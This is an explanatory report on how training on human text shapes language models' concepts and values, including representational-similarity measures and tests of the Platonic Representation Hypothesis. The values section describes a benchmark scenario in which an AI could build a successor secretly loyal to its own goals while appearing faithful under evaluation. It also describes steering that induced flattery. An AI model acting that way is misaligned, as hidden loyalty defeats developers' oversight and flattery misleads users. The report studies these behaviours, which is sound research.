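# How Training on Human Online Text Shapes an AI System's Likeness to Human Thinking and the Values It Acquires

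## What a language model learns from, and the two questions this raises

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a letter or a recipe, it produces a likely next piece, then the piece after that. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people and taken from the internet. An optimisation procedure changes the numbers until the network predicts that text well, without developers writing rules for how the program picks its words.

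Because people wrote the text a language model learns from, we can ask whether the model comes to think as they do, and whether it comes to favour what they favour. Much confusion comes from taking an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other.

### From predictor to assistant

Developers first cut every document into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token; a rare word may take several. The first and longest phase of training, pretraining, then repeats a single exercise. The network receives the beginning of a document and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The procedure looks up which token did come next and adjusts the network so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. The quantity it tries to lower is the loss:

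L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

In words, this is the average, over N tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the smaller the probability, the more it adds. Suppose the text reads "The boy gave the wallet back." With "The" as the starting point, a model might do as follows (the probabilities are invented for illustration):

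| Next token | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| gave | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| wallet | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| back | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The average is about 2.95. Its exponential, the perplexity, is about 19, which means that the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 19 equally likely tokens each time. "Wallet" gets a low probability because a boy can give many things. "Back" gets a high probability, and a model that predicts it well has picked up something about property and about what people do with things they find. But if the author had written "The boy gave the wallet away", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "away", because nothing in the formula concerns what the boy ought to do.

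As its loss falls, a model also learns a lot that it isn't explicitly taught, such as grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks a small research model, Pythia-160m, through its training. Its perplexity on unseen text started at about 63,000, no better than guessing at random from the whole vocabulary, and ended at about 50 after some 300 billion tokens. Over the same training, its score on a test of grammaticality rose from 48%, roughly chance, to 74%. The loss never reaches zero, because the writer could always have written something else. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives the usual formula for the loss, L = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training text, B and β are constants that researchers fit, and E is the unpredictability of the text itself.

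Much of the text is about people, so predicting it requires some understanding of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story completed by a model from the AI company Anthropic. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and in the model's completion David writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to continue such a story, a model has to represent what Linda and David believe and want.

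*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which, unlike most commercial developers, publishes its training text. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a later and much smaller part of pretraining on selected material, added 100 billion, and a short stage on long documents followed. These stages took over 90% of the computing effort and produced a base model, which predicts text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

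All later training is called post-training. For Olmo 3, it has three steps. The model first trains on example conversations. It then trains on pairs of answers to the same request, which shifts probability from the worse answer towards the better one. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Marks and colleagues point out that even without post-training, a base model can act as a crude assistant if the text it is given to continue looks like a conversation with a helpful assistant. In their view, post-training refines a character that the base model could already produce.

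### What is in the text

The Olmo 3 collection gives a fair idea of what language models learn from, though commercial companies may mix their training data differently. Ettinger and colleagues list the shares by source; this report groups the sources in the midtraining mix by type and adds up their shares.

| Kind of text | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% (part of it science-heavy) |
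| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code from public repositories | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | – |
| Research papers with formulas (arXiv) | 0.9% | – |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | – |
| Synthetic text (models wrote or rewrote it) | – | about 57.5% |

Web pages include many kinds of text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a comparable crawl of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections (including discussion forums) 8.3%, creative writing 1.9%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. The crawl therefore contains much more text from bloggers and shops than from people arguing with each other.

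The Olmo 3 table has no separate entry for books. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier collection for the same family of models, lists public-domain books from Project Gutenberg among its sources. Code is also human writing, but people write it primarily for computers to process.

To learn which kinds of text help with which abilities, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests. For a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, the predicted mixture had about six times the usual share of academic writing and three times the usual share of question-and-answer forums. For a test of common sense about everyday scenes, it had nearly six times the usual share of tutorials. Models seem to learn much of what they know about daily life from people explaining how to do things.

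None of this text is a representative sample of what people write online. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, adult sites, pages without English text, and duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality. Its examples of good text came from a forum for simple explanations and from collections of chatbot conversations, so a page scores well if it resembles a helpful answer. In one illustration of the method, the team drops the worst-scoring 40% of a topic and repeats the best 5% seven times. Other filters favor different kinds of text. Wettig and colleagues compared two filters. One roughly halves the share of comment sections and reduces the share of creative writing, while the other raises the share of comment sections by half and nearly triples that of creative writing. Engineers choose such filters to improve test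 scores, but the choice also affects how much arguing and storytelling is in a model's training data.

Synthetic data further complicates the phrase "human text". About 5.9% of the midtraining mix consists of Reddit threads that another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrote as multiple-choice questions. Other parts are worked mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning from other models, and instructions with their answers. The web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and presumably contains many pages drafted by chatbots. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on text written by assistants, and much of the human writing in its training data appears only in paraphrase.

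### What a child gets instead

According to Frank, children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training text into years of listening at 30,000 words a day, counting each token as a word. At that rate, 100 million tokens equal nine years of listening, and the training text of GPT-2, a model from 2019, equals 730 years. By the same conversion, a child would need about 540,000 years to hear the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

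The difference in kind may matter more. A model learns mostly from finished text written by adults, whereas a child hears speech from people who are present, point at things, and react to the child's mistakes. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* reports this contrast as a standing objection to treating language models as models of human learning. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by training models on transcripts of what individual children hear. In *Baby Scale* (2026), which uses recordings from children aged 6 to 36 months, such models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but gained less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Still, the words that the models predicted better tended to be the ones the children learned more readily, so the two kinds of learner have something in common.

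Their learning curves look very different, though. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If every word heard counted the same at any age, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates lay between 10.6 and 13.3, which means that doubling the age multiplies the odds more than a thousandfold. Small GPT-2 models that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of around 1. So children get better at learning words as they grow older, while these models did not get better at it with more training. The evidence on children is a statistical fit to parents' reports, and the models were small. Large models can learn a new word from a few examples within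 a conversation, but typically only after training on vastly more text than any child hears. A difference in how children and models learn also doesn't prove that they end up with different abilities, just as an adult who learned chess from books may see the same threats on the board as one who learned it in the park.

Conversations at home also carry moral content. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* tested simple models whose only knowledge of language came from conversations between caretakers and children aged one to six. These models classified moral judgements about new situations well above chance, though less accurately than models with a richer vocabulary. Children and language models both encounter moral vocabulary in what people say and write, but children also experience conflicts directly, such as when a sibling wants a toy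 back.

### How researchers observe concepts and values

At every step of processing, the network turns each stretch of text into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can record the representations of many words or sentences and check which ones lie close together, for example whether "honest" is nearer to "truthful" than to "wallet", and whether people would group the words in the same way. They can also change the network's activity and observe the effect. Marks and colleagues recount experiments in which researchers found a pattern of activity that was strong when the network processed passages of human flattery. When the researchers added that pattern while the assistant was answering, the assistant flattered. This is better evidence than closeness alone because it ties the representation to behaviour.

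A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as apologising too much. A value, in a model, is a consideration that guides its choices between answers or actions. Researchers infer values from those choices, and the term implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measures such choices with 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make one that is secretly loyal to its own goals but looks faithful to the specification when evaluated. The researchers put each question in eight formats, swapping the order of the options and varying the wording, and count how often the model picks the bad action. The repetition guards against a bias toward option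 A. However, the model's choices in short written scenarios may differ from how it acts during long, real tasks.

It is also unclear whether the choice belongs to the network or to the character it produces. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" would act. Marks and colleagues similarly prefer to ascribe values to the character in the conversation and are wary of ascribing them to the network. The distinction matters a good deal for what happens when the same network produces a different character, though it may make little difference to a user who gets the bad action.

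### Likeness of cognition and likeness of values

Likeness of cognition means shared concepts and ways of reasoning, and likeness of values means shared preferences. Either can occur without the other. A con artist knows what a promise is, what his victim believes and which small truths will earn trust. His concepts may match those of an honest person almost exactly, but his preferences differ. Conversely, a dog may want its owner home safe as much as the family does, without any concept of a car accident or a late train.

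The same holds for models. The model that continued the story of Linda and David had to represent a betrayal of trust, but this is not evidence about whether it would betray anyone. The simple models that learned from family conversations could sort moral judgements, but they had no choices to make. A high score on a moral quiz is mainly evidence about a model's concepts. Finding out what it values requires looking at what it chooses when different values favour different options. Even if it always chose well, that would not show whether it reached its choices by anything like human reasoning.

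The training task settles neither question. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a human is a predictor of sensations at the same level that a model is a predictor of tokens. Whether or not one accepts the parallel, the loss measures only how well a network predicts, not how it does so.

There are three competing answers. The first is that human data makes human-like systems, because a network learns to predict people by simulating human-like characters, one of which is the assistant. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that a system that predicts people need not resemble them, because predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one. The third answer, the convergence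 hypothesis, attributes the likeness to the world itself rather than to the people who wrote the data, and holds that any capable enough learner arrives at the same picture of the world whatever data it learns from. This claim is about concepts and by itself predicts nothing about values.

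## How similarity is measured, and whether text and images lead to the same representation

If the convergence hypothesis is right, a network trained only on text should come to represent the world in much the same way as a network trained only on photographs. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks move towards one shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more data and tasks, whatever their modality (the kind of input they take, such as text, images or sound). They also tested the idea, and other researchers have since repeated the test with more data and other measures of similarity. The result depends heavily on the measure, so this section describes the measures first.

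### Comparing relations instead of numbers

Two models' representations can't simply be compared number by number. One model may represent "dog" by a list of 768 numbers and another by a list of 4,096. Equal lengths would not help much, because training starts from random values and nothing in the loss ties the fifth number in the list to any particular meaning. One could rotate all of a model's representations at some layer, build the reverse rotation into the next layer, and get exactly the same output, though the numbers at that layer could be completely different.

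Rotating a representation does not change how close items are to each other. If "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "car" before the rotation, it still is afterwards. Researchers therefore give two models the same set of items, measure how close the items are to each other within each model, and compare the two patterns. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned pictures. The vision model gets the picture, the language model gets the caption, and each pair counts as one item.

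### Three measures and a small example

Suppose a text model and an image model each place five things on a line (the positions are invented):

| | dog | wolf | cat | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Images | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Both models have the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. But the dog's closest neighbour is the wolf in the text model and the cat in the image model.

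Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of items in each model and correlates the two lists. It usually relies on a rank correlation, Spearman's rho, which takes account only of the order of the values and ignores their size:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is the difference between the rank of pair i in one list and its rank in the other. Rho is 1 if both lists have the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The dog–wolf pair ties for the smallest distance in the text model (rank 1.5) but ranks fourth in the image model, so its d is −2.5. The five items make ten pairs, and their squared differences add up to 33, which gives ρ = 1 − 198/990 = 0.80. (Ties make the formula slightly inexact, but the rounded result is the same.) For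 the three animals alone, the two orders are reversed, so ρ is −1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. It first subtracts the average item from every item. It then takes the inner product of each pair, which means multiplying their two lists position by position and adding up the results. The inner product is large when two items differ from the average in the same direction. With Kᵢⱼ for the similarity of items i and j in one model and Lᵢⱼ in the other, the basic version is

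CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly stretching a representation leaves it unchanged. The five items score 0.96. The wide gap between animals and vehicles dominates the sums, so the swap of wolf and cat hardly matters.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores everything except who is close to whom. For each item, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each model and asks what share of them the two models have in common. The score is the average of that share over all n items:

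score = (1/n) Σ |Nₖ(i, text) ∩ Nₖ(i, images)| / k

| Item | Nearest in text | Nearest in images | Two nearest in text | Two nearest in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf | cat | wolf, cat | cat, wolf |
| wolf | dog | cat | dog, cat | cat, dog |
| cat | wolf | dog | wolf, dog | dog, wolf |
| car | lorry | lorry | lorry, cat | lorry, wolf |
| lorry | car | car | car, cat | car, wolf |

For k = 1, only the car and the lorry match, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. For k = 2, the animals match completely and the vehicles by half, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. Because there are only two other animals for each animal to match with, the complete match at k = 2 shows only that both models group the animals together. The models still differ on which animals are closest to each other.

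The same two models thus score 0.96, 0.80 or 0.4, depending on what is measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes treating each measure as a test with a pass mark and describing what two models share by the set of tests they pass. This seems more sensible than arguing over which single score is correct.

It also helps to know the highest possible score. If the same people rated the same word pairs twice and their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.8, researchers shouldn't expect a model's ratings to correlate with theirs at 1. This upper limit, which depends on how consistent the reference data are, is called the noise ceiling. It matters most when researchers compare a model with human word ratings or brain recordings. When they compare two models, the closest equivalent is the score that two good models of the same modality reach with each other.

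### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and checked how many of 19 other visual tasks each model could handle. The models that handled many tasks resembled each other closely, while those that handled few varied a lot.

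The comparison across modalities used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The comparison scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score, because nobody knew in advance at which layer a likeness would appear. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models closer to DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. More detailed captions also raised the similarity scores.

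But the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap is noise or a major difference. They had also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks should converge. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to get stronger with size, so large networks should not each end up with a different complicated solution.

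They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Separate events happen one after another, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A learner sees two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. For the best possible learner of this type, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

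PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This is the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than they would if they were independent. Since every event has one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, and both learners arrive at the same table of similarities. As a partial check with real data, Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often pixels of different colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of colour words. Both kinds of map roughly resembled how people perceive colours.

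The assumption that each description matches exactly one picture fails for real data. A caption can't convey everything about a total solar eclipse, for example, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to express in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences in information would limit how similar the representations can become, but leave open whether the limit matters in practice. Language models also don't train on the task in the proof. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a related theorem for a different kind of training, which uses pairs of views of the same state of the world. If text and images render the same world and the pairs link the same states, the representations learned from each are identical up to a rotation. Next-token prediction doesn't use such pairs,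 and Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models match vision models only partly, and mostly because of their size. Their own text encoder, with 109 million adjustable numbers, matched vision models better than language models 660 times larger did. Predicting human text therefore appears to be an inefficient way to reach the same representation as vision models, even if convergence is possible in principle.

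*Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but argues that the mathematics shows only shared statistics of what occurs with what, which doesn't justify claims about a reality behind the data. For likeness to humans, the more practical problem is that people produced both the text and the photographs. They photograph weddings and dogs far more often than the undersides of tables. A match between text and images could therefore come from the world itself or from what people find worth recording, and comparing text with images cannot easily show which. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry about developers, who often aim for human-like systems and may steer their models that way.

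The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which covered humans from the start. Under this hypothesis, most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away, so a short summary captures nearly everything relevant. For example, predicting how a gas will push a piston requires its pressure, not the position of each molecule. A wide range of learners, human or artificial, should then find the same summaries useful and form the same high-level concepts. The hypothesis requires learners to agree on concepts such as "tree" or "pressure", but not on the exact distance between every pair of things. Agreement on categories without agreement on detail would therefore weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than Wentworth's.

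### How much similarity arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning. One reason is width, the number of values in each representation. With few items and many values per item, some patterns match by chance, so CKA is above zero even for two unrelated models. This chance level grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. The other reason is depth. When only the best score among all pairs of layers is kept, that score rises with the number of pairs searched. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

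To correct the score, they keep one model's items in order and randomly shuffle the other's, so that the caption of a lighthouse may be paired with the picture of a horse. They repeat this many times, recomputing the score and searching again for the best pair of layers each time. They then count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the typical score from shuffled data.

After this correction, the convergence in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, whose chance level is low and doesn't depend on width, remained significant between text and images, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

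### The test on fifteen million pairs

Which items count as near neighbours depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, a sports car's ten nearest neighbours may include a bus simply because there are few other cars. A text model and an image model can then agree on neighbours only because they have few alternatives. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with much larger collections.

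They kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among a million Wikipedia pairs, and then among 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. These scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbours among 15 million is less than one in a million, but the two models share almost none of their closest neighbours.

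Some decline is expected, because finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is much harder than among a thousand. The most informative comparison is therefore between models that take the same kind of input. Two language models of different sizes, and likewise two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged collections, so the task is evidently feasible for such pairs.

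Koepke and colleagues also set k to 1% of the collection at every size, and the score between text and images then stayed roughly the same as the collection grew. At 15 million pairs, 1% is 150,000 pictures, enough for a very broad category. Within such a category, the two models sort things differently. In one illustration, both models find a reasonable closest match for a car, but the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. The neighbourhoods on which Gröger and colleagues still found agreement after their correction also covered around 1% of the collection, which was small, so the "local" agreement in that study may be agreement on broad categories too.

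On the original 1,024 pairs, stronger language models matched vision models better. That trend disappeared when similarity was measured with ten neighbours among a million pairs, and returned when the number of neighbours was raised to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also evaluated 55 language models on the original small collection to see whether recent models followed the trend from older ones. When model strength was measured by tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the older trend predicted the recent models' similarity scores worse than guessing their average would have. Leaving out every model with post-training made no difference. The trend partly continued on two easier measures, language prediction and common sense. All of these comparisons used versions of DINOv2 as the vision model, so the effect of improving both kinds of model together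 remains untested.

Koepke and colleagues also used data with up to 12 images per caption or 11 captions per image, and found that the nearest-neighbour score fell as they added more images or captions. When several pictures share a caption, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture from that group, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption for other pictures. They consider this a weakness of the score, since it would lower the result even for two models that organise the world in the same way.

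To locate the disagreement, the researchers used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, and had another model write captions of up to 500 words to test whether short captions were the problem. Similarity rose with caption length but levelled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the level that two vision models reach with each other. Text and images reached 83–92% of that level on CKA, which mostly reflects the broad layout, but only 51–58% on RSA, which takes account of the full ordering. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, the RSA score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the finer ones. Language models from different families ordered the items within a class almost identically (0.94–0.98), so these finer directions were not noise.

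Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share coarse structure but don't converge on one representation. One of their results suggests a slightly milder wording, because it shows some agreement within categories too. Within single classes, the RSA score between text and images was 77–85% of the score between two vision models, a smaller relative shortfall than for the collection as a whole. The paper does establish that there is a gap between text and images that neither stronger language models nor longer captions close.

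Text and images seem to share mostly content, not appearance. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used 1,000 everyday scenes to measure how well a linear formula could predict a vision model's representations from a language model's, and vice versa. The prediction worked best in the middle and late layers. Turning the photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees made it only slightly less accurate, but removing the people and objects and leaving only the background made it much less accurate. Scrambling the captions' word order also reduced accuracy, but only when predicting the language model from the vision model. When people preferred one of two images for the same prompt, the preferred image also tended to match the prompt better across the two models. He, Trott and Khosla take this as evidence of fine-grained agreement. The result does show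 that the match is sensitive to how well an image fits its caption. However, a linear formula can ignore whatever the two models organise differently, so the result is compatible with the low neighbour scores on large collections.

The levelling-off is less certain than the gap between modalities. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that similarity keeps rising with model strength for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, so poor Wikipedia captions may explain some of the levelling-off. It also finds that separately trained text and vision models can match each other better than the two halves of models built to link images with text. Even so, their similarity remains well below that of two models of the same modality, which is Koepke and colleagues' main point.

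The researchers who proposed the hypothesis do not appear to have published a reply. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements, but don't report what he argued. Three months before their paper, he told Quanta Magazine that half the community found the hypothesis obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong, and that his team was happy with that. The closest thing to an answer is in the 2024 paper, which predicted a limit on similarity wherever two modalities carry different information. That could explain part of the gap, but it explains less well why richer captions soon stop helping.

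### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models might arrange their concepts differently and still use them in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow (November 2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, examined how representations affect a model's output. For every word, they calculated the direction in which pushing the representation at a given layer would most raise that word's probability, at that position or later. This direction is v = Jᵀu, where u is the word's vector in the output layer and J describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts.

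They then looked for a single rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. A rotation preserves all angles and distances, so if it worked perfectly, the two sets of directions would have the same shape and differ only in their coordinates. They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others.

Rotating directions from one language model into another worked well. Pushing a model towards one word has side effects on other words. For example, pushing towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely. For 300 test words, the side effects of the rotated direction correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction, at middle depth. That is 92% of the correlation achieved by the best linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate.

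The method also worked between text and images, at least in part. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a model that had only read text. They rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and added it while the model processed a photograph of a dog. The model then reported an elephant. In 92% of tests on photographs with two dogs, it named the new object only on the side where they had added the direction. However, Qwen3-VL had trained on images together with text, so it could have learned the correspondence between them from its own data.

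The cleaner test used 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with no text in their training. Adding a rotated direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, and the effect had the expected sign in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model. Transferring directions from classifiers to language models also worked.

This does little to answer the objection about fine structure. The rotated directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the rise went equally to sibling classes (other members of the same category), so a push towards one breed of dog would mostly have been a push towards dogs in general. The rotated direction did carry some specific information, since the intended class came out ahead of all its siblings in 47%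 of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues likewise found a solid match on broad categories and a weak one on the distinctions within them.

People had also influenced the classifiers by choosing the classes used to label their training data. When Murphy and Brostow tried DINOv2, which learns without labels, the agreement in how representations affect output disappeared, although the representations still matched to some extent. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of agreement requires a model trained all the way to a meaningful output. The result could also be a sign that part of the likeness comes from human categories in the training signal and not from the images.

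### Untrained networks as a baseline

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) found that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning makes networks alike. The study compared how 14 models represented 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with versions of these models that still had their random starting values. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435).

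Usama and Chang attribute this to architecture. All of these models are transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each layer adds its result to the output of earlier layers and cannot draw on later words in the text. Even before training, when a model's values are random, this design handles every text in a similar manner, so two untrained models will tend to treat the same pairs of problems as similar. Training then makes each model specialise in its own way, and the models become less alike. On this account, two trained models can score as highly similar partly because they share a design. A high score would then be weak evidence that the models had learned the same thing, let alone that they had learned to represent the world as people do.

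The two numbers should be treated with some caution, because trained models score much higher in the paper's other analyses, between 0.83 and 0.94. The result evidently depends on which layers and problems are compared. CKA also tends to be inflated when there are only 800 items and thousands of values per item, as Gröger and colleagues showed. And Murphy and Brostow found that training increased similarity. When they reset the inner layers of ten language models to random values but kept the trained output layer, the CKA between the models' output directions was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the fully trained models. Architecture alone does seem able to produce a lot of similarity, so a score should be compared with that of untrained models before anyone attributes it to the data. It is still unclear whether training adds to that similarity or reduces it, and the answer may depend on what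 is measured.

Architecture is a less likely explanation for the match between text and images. When Murphy and Brostow reset the layers of the image classifiers to random values, the effect of the directions fell to less than a third of its original size. Usama and Chang compared only language models with each other, so their baseline doesn't test matches between text and images.

They also studied reasoning, splitting each model's layers at the point where its representation first predicts whether it will answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it, so the models encode a question in similar ways and then differ in how they produce an answer. They were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), which is odd if similarity comes from representing the world accurately.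 In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76), perhaps because arithmetic allows few correct methods, while a question about science or everyday life can allow several.

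## What text conveys about sensory experience, and what it leaves out

A text-only model's knowledge of the senses depends on what people put into words. People who caption a photograph of a car, for example, tend to name the make and leave out the angle, so a model that reads only captions learns more about makes than about angles. Grounding is the connection of a word's meaning to perception and action, beyond its connection to other words. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes a long dispute about it. One camp holds that concepts get their meaning from the senses, the body and the situations people find themselves in, while the other treats concepts as abstract symbols, much like words in a "language of thought". *Language writ large* takes the view that language models have no grounding in perception and action. Even so, the people who wrote the training text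 could see, hear and taste, and what they perceived affected which words they used together.

### How the senses leave traces in text

Words for similar sensations tend to occur in similar company. Suppose we count how often three colour words appear near four other words (the numbers are invented):

| | sunset | fire | grass | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
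| green | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

To compare two colours, we divide the inner product of their rows by the lengths of both rows:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

This cosine similarity is 0.98 for red and orange but only 0.25 for red and green. Orange ends up close to red even though none of the counts pairs one colour with another. Prediction has a similar effect in a language model, though the model doesn't keep such a table. If "sour" and "tart" are both likely to come before "rhubarb", the model can lower its loss by representing them alike.

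Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that the statistics of language contain associations such as hot with red and cold with blue. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that language models trained on text alone capture part of the way people perceive colours to be arranged.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested how far this extends beyond colour. They described pairs of stimuli in text to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked how similar the two were. Tones, for example, were described by their frequencies and colours by their web colour codes. They collected ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements. The best model's correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for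 colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The consonant result is stronger than it looks, because the judgements of two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.63.

Tones generally seem less similar to people the further apart they are, but two tones an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, seem alike again. The models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly that distance. The human pitch data were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them, but they may still have relied on textbook knowledge. GPT-4 mentioned octaves when it explained 10 of its 13 ratings for such pairs, and even someone who has never heard a note can read that doubling its frequency gives the same note. To test whether everyday associations would be enough, the researchers replaced each colour with words that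 people associated with it. The correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.53, which is still substantial.

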